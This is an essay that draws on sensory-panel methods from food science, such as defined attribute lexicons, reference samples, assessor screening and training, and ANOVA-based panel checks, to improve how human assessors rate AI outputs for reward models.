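Creaminess is a good test of whether a few terms can stand in for a broad quality, because food scientists have been trying to do this since the 1970s. According to de Wijk and colleagues, research published in 1977 predicted creaminess from thickness, smoothness and slipperiness. Later studies, mainly of dairy products, needed only the first two. A page on risotto from Imperial College London gives a formula by Kokini and Cussler:

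creaminess = thickness^0.54 × smoothness^0.84

Doubling the thickness multiplies creaminess by 2^0.54, or about 1.45. Doubling the smoothness multiplies it by 2^0.84, or about 1.79, and doubling both multiplies it by 2.6. Each exponent has a margin of error of 0.1, so the multiplier for thickness could be anywhere from 1.36 to 1.56, and the one for smoothness from 1.67 to 1.92. These ranges don't overlap, which suggests that smoothness matters more. According to the formula, a recipe that is half as smooth as another has to be about 2.9 times as thick to seem equally creamy.

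This is much more useful to a cook than "make it creamier", but it would be of little use if it described only the foods used to derive it. Weenen, Jellema and de Wijk (2006), in *Prediction of creamy mouthfeel based on texture attribute ratings of dairy desserts*, fitted a later model to a panel's texture ratings of 40 experimental custards, then applied it to products from shops. Its predictions correlated at 0.84 with the measured creaminess of commercial custards, and at 0.90 with that of commercial yoghurts, which a different panel had judged. A correlation doesn't show that the predicted scores were at the right level, but the model evidently tracked creaminess for new people and a new product.

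Such models are harder to extend beyond dairy desserts. De Wijk and colleagues found that thicker commercial mayonnaises were less creamy, the opposite of what the formula predicts, and suggest that some were too thick. Rougher foods were usually less creamy, but the reverse was true across a wide range of foods that included cream cheese. De Wijk and colleagues think the thickness of cream cheese may outweigh its roughness.

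Creaminess also depends on flavour. Vanilla and dairy flavours made custards creamier, and starchy off-flavours made them less so. Most of these effects disappeared when the tasters wore nose clips, so smell was probably responsible. In *Odor–Taste–Texture Interactions as a Promising Strategy to Tackle Adolescent Overweight*, overweight adolescents rated a plain pudding at 5.5 for creaminess and versions with added butter aroma at 6.9 and 8.2. A list of only texture terms could not account for that difference.

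Defined terms therefore capture creaminess quite well, provided they include flavour and the products are similar to those used to build the model. The mayonnaise result is a warning for scoring AI outputs, because a relationship found in one set of answers may reverse in another. For example, more detail may make a short answer more helpful but a long one less helpful.

### When an attribute has no scale

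A missing term leaves a gap in the description and can also distort the other ratings, because raters may dump the unnamed attribute into them. Clark and Lawless (1994), in *Limiting Response Alternatives in Time-Intensity Scaling*, gave panellists two drinks, one with a sweetener and an aromatic flavour and one with only the sweetener. The panellists rated each drink repeatedly over 90 seconds, in some sessions on a sweetness scale alone and in others on scales for both sweetness and flavour.

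The flavour made the drink seem sweeter in both cases, but the effect was larger when sweetness was the only scale. Part of the effect may be genuine, since the mind tends to combine taste and smell. The extra increase must come from the rating form, because the drinks were the same. Even panellists who had used both scales in an earlier session inflated their sweetness ratings when they had only the sweetness scale.

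*Dumping effects measured in cream cakes* describes a larger experiment with a more reassuring result. The researchers made nine savoury cream cakes that differed in salt and in whether they contained ham. A group of 102 untrained people rated only saltiness. Another 98 people, who had passed a selection test, rated saltiness along with other attributes, half of them on four scales and half on eight. Saltiness scores differed clearly with the number of scales (F = 25.1, where values near 1 would suggest no effect). But the number of scales had no significant effect on how the cakes compared with each other, and the researchers concluded that dumping does not affect how well people tell products apart.

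That conclusion may be too optimistic. If people were recording the taste of ham as saltiness, the scores of cakes with ham should have shifted more than those of cakes without it, and the analysis found no significant sign of this. The general shift could have come from a difference in training, since the people with one scale were untrained and the others were trained. So the experiment may have shown little dumping. In the study by Clark and Lawless, the form did change the comparison between the flavoured and unflavoured drinks. Reward models learn from comparisons, so a form that raises every score by half a point does no harm, but one that raises only the scores of flavoured drinks teaches the model something false.

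A feedback form might ask about accuracy and completeness but not tone or length. An assessor who finds an answer condescending may then take a point off accuracy, and one impressed by a long answer may add a point to completeness. A reward model trained on those scores would learn to judge accuracy partly by tone and completeness partly by length.

A developer can measure dumping by writing a polite and a curt version of the same answers, with identical facts. One group of assessors rates the accuracy of both versions on a form that also has a tone scale, and another group uses a form without one. Suppose the curt versions score 0.5 lower on accuracy than the polite ones without the tone scale, and 0.1 lower with it. The difference of 0.4 is dumping, and the remaining 0.1 is more likely to be a halo effect or chance.

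An unnecessary scale can also distort ratings. In one of the studies by Clark and Lawless, people rated plain sugar solutions as less sweet when the form also had a flavour scale, perhaps because they divided one sensation between two scales. The form needs scales for what people notice in the samples, and the panel's own words are the best guide to that.

### A short lexicon for natural speech

*QualiSpeech* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of about 14,600 clips of real and synthetic English speech. Listeners scored each clip from 1 to 5 on background noise, distortion, speaking speed, continuity, listening effort, naturalness and overall quality. They also gave their impression of the voice, described any noise, distortion or unnatural pauses, and noted when these occurred. The 25 listeners were native Mandarin speakers with good English. Each clip took about six minutes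 to judge, so only one person judged it.

Wang and colleagues then trained an audio-capable language model to predict the scores. The best version's predictions correlated with the listeners' scores at 0.70 for noise, 0.66 for overall quality, 0.62 for naturalness, 0.61 for distortion and only 0.32 for speed. By this measure, the broad qualities were no harder to learn than most of the narrow ones. Speed had the highest share of exactly correct predictions, so its correlation was probably low because most clips had a similar speed.

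The seven scales need some changes before they can serve as a lexicon. Naturalness is the quality to be broken down, so it can't also be one of the parts. Listening effort is mostly a result of the other attributes, and it also depends on how well the listener knows English. The labels for noise run from "Not noticeable" to "Very intrusive", which mixes the amount of noise with how much it bothers someone. A 5 is the best score for noise and distortion, but for speed it means "Very fast", and the ideal is near 3. Yet the language model that summarized the ratings was told that higher was better for every factor.

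The version below uses the strict definition of naturalness, likeness to a recording of a person. A higher number always means more of the attribute. The terms for pitch and wrong sounds draw on *Beyond Naturalness*, and the term for accent draws on the experiment by Onda and colleagues.

| Term | Definition | 1 means | 5 means | Reference samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | Sound that doesn't come from the speaker | None | As loud as the voice | A clean recording, and the same one with café noise at the level of the voice |
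| Distortion | Buzzing, metallic or warbling sound in the voice itself | None | On every word | A clean recording, and a heavily compressed copy |
| Misplaced breaks | Pauses or cuts inside a phrase | None | Several in each sentence | "I dropped my keys" spoken normally, and with a pause after every word |
| Speed | Pace compared with ordinary conversation | Very slow | Very fast | One sentence at half, normal and double speed |
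| Pitch movement | How far the voice rises and falls | One constant note | Large swings on most words | A recording with its pitch held constant, and one with its pitch range exaggerated |
| Wrong sounds | Sounds that turn a word into a different word or a non-word | None | In most words | "Seed" spoken correctly, and as "seeb" |
| Foreign accent | Strength of the accent, ignoring wrong sounds | None | Very strong | Recordings of learners at different levels |

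Background noise and accent aren't part of naturalness under this definition, since real people have accents and speak in noisy cafés. They are on the list so that listeners have a place to record them, and the developer can leave both out of the naturalness score. Speed is also listed so that listeners can record it, even though a program can measure it.

As far as possible, each reference sample should differ from the clean recording in only one attribute. If the noisy sample were also distorted, listeners might learn to treat noise and distortion as a single attribute. The references in the table mark the ends of each scale. A real lexicon would also need references for the middle, which assessors would hear repeatedly during training.

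This list is a first draft, equivalent to the coffee researchers' work with their first 13 coffees. The next step would be to try it on clips from many systems, with space for remarks about anything it lacks. For instance, it has no term for breathing, or for a voice that changes into someone else's halfway through a sentence, which Bamgbose and colleagues include. The list would then need a final test on very good voices that differ only slightly.

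### The same for helpfulness

Helpfulness is harder to break down because most of its parts depend on the question. One solution is to build the references around a single prompt, such as "How do I descale a kettle, and how often should I do it?" A good answer might say to boil water with white vinegar, let it stand, rinse the kettle and repeat every month or two. Each reference then changes that answer in one way.

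| Term | Definition | What the reference changes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Statements that a reliable source contradicts | Says that cooking oil dissolves limescale |
| Missing parts | Parts of the question that the answer leaves out | Doesn't say how often |
| Surplus text | Sentences that could go without leaving any part unanswered | Adds a paragraph on the history of kettles |
| Disorder | Steps or points in an order that makes them hard to follow | Explains rinsing before it mentions vinegar |
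| Warmth | Friendly, personal wording | Rewrites the steps as bare commands |

"Surplus text" replaces HelpSteer2's verbosity rating. A program can count the words, so the assessor only has to judge which are unnecessary. For false claims, the instructions matter more than the definition. Assessors who rely on their impressions may mistake length for accuracy, so the lexicon should include an instruction to check every claim against a named source, and the developer should give assessors enough time to do it.

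None of these terms measures whether the answer helped. Someone with a blocked coffee machine may learn nothing from an answer about kettles, even a perfect one. Warmth may please one user and irritate another, so the definition covers only how much warmth there is, and the person who asked the question judges whether that amount is right.

### What a list of terms can miss

A quality may be more than its listed parts, so a voice could satisfy every term and still sound slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues' results from speech are weak evidence for this. They gave GPT-4o-mini the listeners' own scores for the separate aspects and asked it to work out the overall score, and it was exactly right only 46% of the time. The evidence is weak because a near miss counted as an error and each overall score came from one person, who might have given a different score the next day.

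Other speech data suggest that ratings of specific attributes explain much of the variation in overall quality. In *Audio Large Language Models Can Be Descriptive Speech Quality Evaluators*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2,500 clips rated for noise, coloration (an unnatural tone in the sound), interruptions and loudness. Coloration correlated with overall quality at 0.82, and loudness at 0.81. These high correlations could partly reflect a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a clip influences the rating of each attribute.

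Quality sometimes depends on how two parts fit together, and a defined term can describe that fit just as it can describe a single property. In one clip for *Beyond Naturalness*, a euphoric voice announces the death of a beloved dog. The words and the voice are each fine, but they don't match, and Bamgbose and colleagues have a term for whether the emotion suits the content. It seems unlikely that anyone could list all such pairings of parts for a joke or a short story.

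A developer can check a list of terms by also collecting an overall rating, using the terms to predict it, and looking at the outputs where the prediction is furthest off. If the gap disappears when new assessors judge the same outputs, it was probably noise. If it remains, the list may lack a term, and the developer can ask the assessors what they noticed. The list may also be complete but combined in the wrong way, as when a formula gives credit for thickness to a mayonnaise that is already too thick. In that case the error will vary with a term already on the list, and the developer can correct it by changing how the terms are weighted.

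The overall rating is most useful for this purpose if it comes from people who didn't score the individual terms. An assessor who has just marked an answer down for three false claims will probably not call it helpful, and one who gives the overall rating first may adjust the individual scores to match it. Like food companies, AI developers could have a small trained group score the terms and ask ordinary users for the overall rating.

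## Choosing and training assessors

Even a well-defined term is little use to someone who can't notice the attribute or who uses the scale differently from everyone else. Sensory scientists therefore test volunteers for a panel and train those who pass. The current edition of the international standard for this work, ISO 8586 (*Sensory analysis*, 2023), describes a panel as a measuring instrument whose results depend on its members.

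### From volunteer to trained assessor

ISO distinguishes four kinds of assessor. Naive assessors meet no particular criterion, screened assessors have passed tests of their senses, and trained assessors have also learned a method. Expert assessors have enough training and experience to judge various products consistently. A company can recruit its own staff as assessors, but ISO advises against using people closely involved with the product.

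Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, cite an estimate that 30% of volunteers aren't sensitive or reliable enough. This fits the advice in *RTBfoods Sensory Analysis Manual* (Maraval, Forestier-Chiron and Bugaud, 2018) to recruit and train 1.5 people for every place on the panel.

Screening begins with tests of sensory acuity. In one of the manual's tests, candidates taste ten glasses of a sour, bitter or astringent solution and mark how strong each one is. Eight glasses get steadily stronger, but the trainer adds a glass of water and a repeat of an earlier strength among them. Candidates who assume that each glass is stronger than the last will get the water and the repeat wrong.

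Candidates also have to put what they perceive into words. The German Agricultural Society's *Practice guide for sensory panel training* (DLG, 2017) explains how the previous edition of the standard tested this. Candidates smelled a series of odours and earned three points for the right name or the most common association, two for a general description, and one for a suitable association that came up only in discussion. An older German standard set the pass mark at 70% for odours and 80% for textures. A developer could screen annotators in a similar way by planting faults in a few answers and asking candidates to describe what is wrong.

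A strict test keeps out people who are guessing, but it also rejects some good candidates. For *Aromatypicity of Austrian Pinot Blanc Wines*, 38 people attended training courses and 12 qualified. To qualify, they had to find the odd sample in at least 8 of 12 triangle tests. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of passing, but someone who is right two-thirds of the time on average, twice the rate of guessing, still has a 37% chance of failing. Retesting people who narrowly fail would recover some of the good candidates.

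The panel for *Sensory Evaluation of Effervescent Nutritional Supplements* trained for an hour a week over four months. Its members first learned to match unlabelled reference samples to the terms on their list. They then ranked four or five samples by intensity, and finally scored each sample from 0 to 10, with a reference sample at each end of the scale. This order makes problems easier to diagnose, because a person who gives odd scores for bitterness has already shown that they can recognise and rank it.

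Some terms take much more practice than others. In *A Study on the Influence of the Use of Sulphur Dioxide*, a paper on brandy, panellists first tried to name the reference samples without labels. They identified "fruity" and "spiced" every time but "toasted" only 20% of the time. They then went back to the labelled samples before taking another test.

Feedback can come from a person or a computer. Maraval and colleagues have the trainer go through the right answers with the whole group after each test. *Feedback calibration* describes an experiment with 16 novice wine tasters, randomly split into two groups. One group discussed its performance at the end of each session, while a computer immediately showed the other how its scores compared with an experienced panel's targets. According to *Applying enhanced descriptive sensory analysis training* (2007), panels with immediate feedback need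 fewer sessions to match conventionally trained ones. That claim comes from Compusense, which developed the method. The method also depends on the quality of the experienced panel's scores.

A course can end with a final test, but panellists still need checks afterwards. The second part of the German guide, by Hanrieder, Sippel and colleagues (2018), recommends these at least once a year, because illness, age and medication can change people's senses, and skills fade without practice.

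### Examples and counter-examples

One reference sample is enough to teach "sweet". Sugar water differs from plain water almost only in sweetness, so the panellist is unlikely to misunderstand the word. Heavy cream is a much worse reference for "creamy", because it is thick and smooth and tastes of dairy. A panellist who has tasted only cream doesn't know which of these properties make something creamy.

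Suppose a panel leader wants "creamy" to mean thick and smooth, whatever the flavour. The word might require any combination of thickness, smoothness and flavour, or none of them, so it has eight possible meanings. The table shows how many remain after each sample.

| Sample | Thick | Smooth | Dairy flavour | Panel leader's verdict | Meanings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Creamy | 8 |
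| Mayonnaise | Yes | Yes | No | Creamy | 4 |
| Grainy ricotta | Yes | No | Yes | Not creamy | 2 |
| Skimmed milk | No | Yes | Yes | Not creamy | 1 |

Mayonnaise shows that a creamy food doesn't need dairy flavour, and the two counter-examples show that it must be both smooth and thick. Cream has all the usual properties, so it doesn't show which are necessary, and more examples like it would have added little. Samples that have some of the usual properties but not others are more useful. Real creaminess comes in degrees and depends partly on flavour, so a panel would need more samples than this, including some in the middle of the scale.

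Another solution is to replace a loose term with a precise one. In *What is Sensory Evaluation?* (Ervin, 2023), Ali Schultz of New Belgium Brewing says her panellists learn to say "isoamyl acetate" instead of "banana". A banana can smell of anything from green fruit to brown sludge, whereas the chemical has one smell, like banana candy. This works for beer because the chemical is for sale. There is no pure sample of helpfulness, so annotators need sets of examples.

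The same applies to a narrower term such as padding. If the only padded answer an annotator sees is a long one, they may learn that long answers are padded. A developer can prevent this by also showing them a long answer in which every sentence is needed and a short one that repeats itself.

### Counting chews

Assessors can disagree about physical attributes too. In *Textural and physicochemical predictors of sensory texture and sweetness of boiled plantain*, Kouassi, Assemand and colleagues (2020) trained 13 people to describe boiled plantain. The panel settled on six terms, but its members perceived chewiness differently. This is understandable, because the definition covered either the energy or the number of chews needed before swallowing, and a person might chew a tough piece a few times hard or many times gently.

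Kouassi and colleagues had each panellist take a slice about 1 centimetre thick and 3 centimetres across, chew it once a second and count the chews before swallowing. The counts still varied greatly, because some people chew everything longer than others. The researchers therefore put each person's counts on a relative scale before converting them to scores from 0 to 10.

A simple version of this is to divide each count by the person's own average. If one person needs 10 chews for a ripe slice and 30 for a green one, and another needs 20 and 60, both get 0.5 for the ripe slice and 1.5 for the green one. This removes the effect of one person habitually chewing longer while keeping the difference between the slices.

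The force needed to puncture or compress the plantain accounted for more than 72% of the variation in the resulting firmness and chewiness scores. This shows that the scores were meaningful, although the samples ranged from green to fully ripe, which makes a strong relationship easier to find. The study did not compare these scores with chewiness scores from before the procedure, so it does not show how much the counting improved them.

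Temperature also affects texture, so the panel started tasting each sample when it had cooled to 60°C. To finish training, panellists had to score identical samples within 2 points of each other and stay reasonably close to the panel's average. They had to meet both standards on at least 70% of the attributes, which meant five of the six.

Assessors need similar rules for counting false claims in an AI answer. An instruction to count errors doesn't define a single claim, so one assessor may treat "Paris, the capital of France, has ten million people" as one claim and another may treat it as two. It also doesn't specify whether to record the share of claims that are false as well as the number, which a developer might want because longer answers contain more claims.

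### How much training helps

Sensory scientists have long argued about whether training is worth the cost. Ares and Varela cite eight studies in which it improved people's ability to tell samples apart and three in which it had no effect. These counts don't measure the size of the benefit. Trained people outperform others mainly on the kinds of samples they trained on, and one study found no advantage on unfamiliar ones. For AI feedback, this suggests that annotators who trained on an older model's answers may need new practice when the model changes.

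*Effect of product knowledge on profiling performance comparing various sensory laboratories* compared five panels and found that experience checking the quality of the specific product helped people discriminate more than experience describing many different products. The researchers took this as a sign that panellists learn words and where to direct their attention, rather than developing sharper senses.

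Short training can also lead different people to group products similarly, even if some still know the terms better than others. In *Effect of Product Involvement on Panels' Vocabulary Generation, Attribute Identification*, a panel of craft-beer drinkers and a panel of non-drinkers grouped the beers differently at first but similarly after a few sessions. Only the beer drinkers became significantly better at identifying the attributes.

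Castura and Findlay (2005) compared two white-wine panels in *Generating, refining, and calibrating targets* and found that prior training made little difference. One panel separated the wines better on 20 of 46 attributes, which is close to an even split. Both panels had used Compusense's feedback method for this task, so the study shows that newcomers can catch up but doesn't show that training is unnecessary.

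Untrained people can do surprisingly well as a group. Ares and Varela describe a study of vanilla milk desserts in which most consumers could not use a scale to show how the textures differed, and ratings of creaminess varied widely from person to person. Yet the consumers' average ratings led to the same conclusions about which desserts differed as a trained panel's ratings did.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as more people's ratings are averaged. If one trained person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the average of 9 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.9. If one untrained person's ratings have a reliability of 0.1, it takes 81 people to reach 0.9. A developer can therefore pay for training or for more people. But adding people won't correct errors that most of them share, such as failing to notice that an oil has gone rancid or that a confident answer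 is wrong.

Ares and Varela expect trained panels to do better when differences are subtle, and note that the first few sessions bring the largest gains. A few hours of practice with references therefore probably suits most annotation projects better than months of training. Longer training makes sense for a small permanent group that checks fine differences between similar models.

### Teaching people a rule for choosing

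AI developers already use parts of this process. The linguists who rated synthetic speech for *Beyond Naturalness* discussed their disagreements together, much as a tasting panel does. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA clarified its guidelines and removed dissenting annotators at the same stage, so we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement came from better instructions. Removing annotators for disagreeing is also riskier than rejecting a taster who can't taste sugar, because a dissenting annotator may have different preferences.

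*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiments on training. Reward learning relies on an assumption about how people choose, and the researchers tested whether they could make people's choices fit it better. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short paths.

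A person might choose by partial return, the points earned within the path shown, or by regret, the points lost by not making the best available moves. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination and can finish with 50 − 6 = 44 points. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction but collects two coins, earning −1. The vehicle is now nine moves away, so it can finish with at most −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, a regret of 4. Path B goes three moves in the right direction. It earns −3 but can still finish with 44, so its regret is 0. Someone choosing by partial return would therefore prefer A, while someone choosing by regret would prefer B.

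Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to learn one of these rules or neither. The training groups learned to calculate the relevant number, studied a worked example, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. Other experiments displayed the numbers beside each path or changed only the wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Did choices move towards partial return? | Did choices move towards regret? |
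|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people and tested them on the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people and tested them on a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |

Training failed when people learned to calculate regret in the delivery game and then judged paths in a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because these participants reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than those taught partial return. Training also had less room to improve people's choices, since untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

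The evidence for training is weaker than the table makes it look. The trained groups also saw a different question from the control group, so the difference between them combines the effects of training and wording. The statistical tests compared individual choices, up to 500 per group, but these came from only ten people, and each person's choices were probably similar to one another. The results are therefore weaker evidence about people in general than the small p-values suggest.

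Following the rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward function, either. The researchers fitted reward functions to people's choices and checked how often the resulting policies played near-optimally. Training people on regret helped in both games, even though their choices in the new game hadn't measurably shifted towards it. Training them on partial return made the results worse in the original game, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of inferring rewards from that kind of choice.

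Most preference labels for chatbots compare single answers, where these rules differ little. The experiments are more relevant to long conversations and to agents that take many steps, where an assessor must decide whether to reward a lucky result or a sensible decision.

### Whose preferences the labels record

The main objection to training assessors is that it replaces their preferences with the designer's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their training changes only how people express their values. That was true in their experiments because the game set the values, and everyone learned that a coin was worth one point. People who judge a chatbot bring their own values, and the experiments can't show whether training would change them.

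Labels from untrained people may not record their true preferences, however. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage one rule but moved people significantly towards another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were teaching an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Every form and question has some influence, so a developer needs to decide which influences are acceptable.

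Sensory scientists have trained people describe the product and untrained people say what they want. The two groups' tastes sometimes differ. Shepherd, Griffiths and Smith (1988), in *The Relationship Between Consumer Preferences and Trained Panel Responses*, had a trained panel rate its liking for eight dried tomato soups and gave four of them to consumers to try at home. The two groups had different patterns of preference, though tasting at home may account for some of the difference. In a study of olive oil that Ares and Varela cite, most consumers' liking did not match experts' ratings of quality, and fusty, musty and rancid notes made people like an oil more. A producer would make oil that many customers enjoyed less if it used only the experts' scores, and might sell rancid oil if it used only the customers' scores.

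For olive oil, the division still works. The trained panel reports how rancid the oil is, consumers report how much they like it, and the producer decides what to do about the conflict. Helpfulness is harder to divide this way because describing it already involves judging what someone needs. Suppose a parent asks about the dose of a medicine and the answer leaves out a warning. A trained assessor can record the omission, but whether it matters depends on what the parent already knows. An assessor who marks the omission as serious is partly judging what the parent ought to want.

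The parent can't simply take over that judgement, because they may not know the warning exists. Someone who dislikes a food usually has the relevant experience, but a person may like a false answer only because they believe it, in which case their choice reflects a mistake as well as a preference.

One way to separate the two is to ask users for a choice, show them what trained assessors found, and ask again. Users who switch after learning that an answer contains a false claim probably cared about accuracy all along, while those who still prefer the friendlier answer may care more about friendliness. The developer still influences the second choice by deciding which findings to show and how to word them, so it makes sense to record both choices and vary the findings between users.

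## Checking assessors and attributes with statistics

A trained assessor who scores sweetness well may still be guessing about metallic notes, so panel leaders check one attribute at a time by having every assessor score the same samples at least twice. The ISO standard's intended users can see from the results which assessors need retraining and which should leave the panel. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (2021) cites a review in which only 20% of papers had used even one such check.

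### Discrimination, repeatability and agreement

The checks use analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of scores according to where it comes from. One assessor's scores vary for two reasons: the samples have different averages, and repeated scores for the same sample differ. Dividing each amount of variation by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind it, gives two mean squares, MSproduct and MSresidual. Three indices follow:

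- Discrimination, the ability to tell samples apart, is MSproduct / (MSproduct + MSresidual).
- Repeatability is √MSresidual, the typical size of an assessor's own noise in points on the scale. Lower is better.
- Agreement is the correlation between an assessor's average scores and those of the other assessors.

Discrimination runs from 0 to 1, but someone who scores at random gets about 0.5, because both mean squares then measure the same noise. ISO's guidelines measure agreement by correlating each assessor's scores with the average of the whole panel. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* recommends leaving the assessor's own scores out of that average, because including them inflates the correlation.

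### Three assessors and three answers

Suppose three assessors rate the warmth of three answers about descaling a kettle, from 1 (cold) to 10 (warm). The developer wrote answer A to be curt, B neutral and C friendly. Each assessor scores every answer twice, a few days apart.

| Assessor | A (curt) | B (neutral) | C (friendly) | Discrimination | Repeatability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
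| Ana | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 0.97 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Ben | 4.5, 5 | 5.5, 6 | 6.5, 7 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Cara | 7, 8 | 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −1 |

Ana's averages for the three answers are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and her overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from 5.5 are 9, 0 and 9. Multiplying their sum by 2, for the two scores per answer, and dividing by 2 degrees of freedom gives an MSproduct of 18. Her repeated scores always differ by 1, so each score is 0.5 from its answer's average. The squares of these six distances add up to 1.5, and dividing by 3 degrees of freedom gives an MSresidual of 0.5. Her discrimination is therefore 18/18.5, or 0.97, and her repeatability is √0.5, or 0.71.

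Cara discriminates well between answers and her scores are repeatable, but she uses the scale in reverse. Ana's agreement of −1 is misleading, because the index compares her scores with the average of Ben's and Cara's, and Cara's reversed scores outweigh Ben's, which span a narrow range. In a panel this small, one person's mistake can make a good assessor look bad, so it helps to look at the scores themselves. Here the developer can also check them against which answer was meant to be friendly.

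The analysis for the whole panel adds two sources of variation. Assessors may differ in their general scoring level, which is harmless, or in how they separate the answers, which is called the product-by-assessor interaction. This interaction is the variation left in the assessors' averages after subtracting the panel's average score for each answer and each assessor's general level.

| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Mean square after correcting Cara |
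|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (product) | 2 | 2.67 | 24.00 |
| Assessors' general level | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Product-by-assessor interaction | 4 | 12.67 | 2.00 |
| Repeats (residual) | 9 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The developer divides the mean square for the answers by the mean square for the interaction to test whether people in general would see a difference between the answers. This ratio, F, is 0.21, so the panel provides no evidence of a difference. Dividing by the residual mean square instead would give 7.1, which looks significant but shows only that these three people would probably produce similar averages again.

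Suppose Cara confirms that she took 1 to mean "warmest". Subtracting her scores from 11 corrects them. All three assessors then have an agreement of 1, and F rises to 12. If the answers were equally warm, an F at least that high would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Dan can't tell the answers apart and gives each one a 5 and a 6. His repeatability is 0.71, as good as Ana's, but his discrimination is 0. *Flavor Wheel Construction and Sensory Profile Description of Human Milk* warns that a small residual may only mean that the panel failed to distinguish the samples. Ed is inconsistent, giving A a 1 and a 6, B an 8 and a 3, and C a 5 and a 10. His averages agree perfectly with the corrected panel, but his repeatability is 3.54 and his discrimination is 0.39, no better than guessing.

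### Separating scale use from disagreement

Even after the correction, the interaction is significantly larger than the residual, because Ana spreads her scores over 6 points and Ben spreads his over 2. The assessors agree on the order of the answers and on their relative spacing, but an analyst who saw only the significant interaction might conclude that they disagree about warmth.

The mixed assessor model separates these explanations. One way to write it is

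score = a_i + β_i × x_j + d_ij + error

where a_i is assessor i's general level and x_j is how far the panel's average for answer j lies from its overall average. The scaling coefficient β_i says how much assessor i stretches or shrinks the panel's differences, and d_ij is the disagreement that stretching can't explain. A coefficient of 1 means that the assessor uses the same range as the panel. A value above 1 means a wider range, one between 0 and 1 a narrower range, and a negative one a reversed scale.

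In the corrected example, the panel's averages lie −2, 0 and 2 points from its overall average. Ana's lie −3, 0 and 3 points from her own, so her coefficient is 1.5. Ben's is 0.5 and Cara's is 1. Unlike in real data, these coefficients account for the whole interaction and leave no disagreement.

Removing scale differences from the error term also makes it easier to detect differences between products. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* (2015) compared the mixed assessor model with the traditional analysis on 8,619 attributes. Of these, 66.1% showed significant product differences under the mixed assessor model and 60.3% under the traditional analysis. However, the mixed assessor model's confidence intervals were wider than the traditional ones more often than they were narrower.

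*The Mixed Assessor Model and the multiplicative mixed model* (2018) also found, in simulations and real data, more power to detect differences when assessors used different ranges. But a larger F doesn't prove that a method is better. In *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis*, Smilde and Næs point out that F values from different corrections are comparable only if they would follow the same distribution when the products were identical.

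Assessors can use a narrow range of scores for different reasons. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* splits the scaling coefficient into an assessor's general scoring habit and their sensitivity to the particular attribute. An assessor who uses a narrow range for every attribute is probably cautious with numbers, but one who does so only for bitterness may barely taste it.

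The distinction affects whether to rescale the scores. Ben's range and noise are both half of Cara's, so doubling his scores would make them as useful as hers. If his noise were as large as hers, doubling his scores would double the noise too, and they would still be less useful. Without rescaling, a developer who averages ratings gives Ana three times as much influence as Ben over the difference between A and C. Preference labels avoid this problem because Ana and Ben would both choose C as the warmer answer.

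Uneven scale use is common even in trained panels. In *Sensometrics for Food Quality Control*, Brockhoff (2011) found significant differences in scaling for 344 of 564 attributes, or 61%. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* found them for 45.3% of its attributes, which came from SensoBase, a collection of about 1,500 studies according to Schlich in *The analysis of sensory profiling data revisited by scaling*. The second figure is lower partly because its threshold for significance was stricter, 5% instead of Brockhoff's 10%. Both figures are high enough that it makes sense to check scale use before concluding that an attribute is poorly defined.

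### Terms that failed in a trained panel

Statistical checks can show which terms distinguish the samples and how consistently assessors score them. In *Heat Treatment, Cultivar and Formulation Modify the Sensory Properties and Consumer Acceptability*, Karolkowski, Martin and colleagues (2022) trained 21 people for 14 hours on 17 terms for describing faba-bean gels. The panel scored 12 gels twice. Fourteen terms distinguished the gels, but "yeast", "broth" and "mushroom" did not. Repeatability for those 14 terms averaged 1.33 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so a panellist's two scores for the same gel typically differed by about 1.9 points (√2 times the repeatability).

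| Term | F for differences between gels | F for the interaction | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green note | 12.74 | 0.90 | 2.06 |
| Salty | 10.29 | 2.25 (significant) | 1.27 |
| Yeast | 1.20 | 1.87 (significant) | 1.15 |
| Broth | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Mushroom | 0.81 | 1.49 (significant) | 1.15 |

Panellists' scores were least repeatable for "green note", an aroma of peas and grass, yet it was one of the best terms for telling the gels apart. Some gels had so much more of it than others that even noisy scores could separate them. Scores for "yeast" and "mushroom" were much more repeatable but didn't separate the gels at all.

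Karolkowski and colleagues conclude that the gels had similar amounts of all three failed aromas. That fits "broth", where neither the gels nor the interaction had a detectable effect. It fits "yeast" and "mushroom" less well, because their significant interactions suggest that individual panellists perceived differences but disagreed about them, so they cancelled out in the average. For "yeast", a likely cause is the definition, "Aroma of yeast and cheese". A panellist who noticed cheese and one who noticed yeast could both have followed it correctly.

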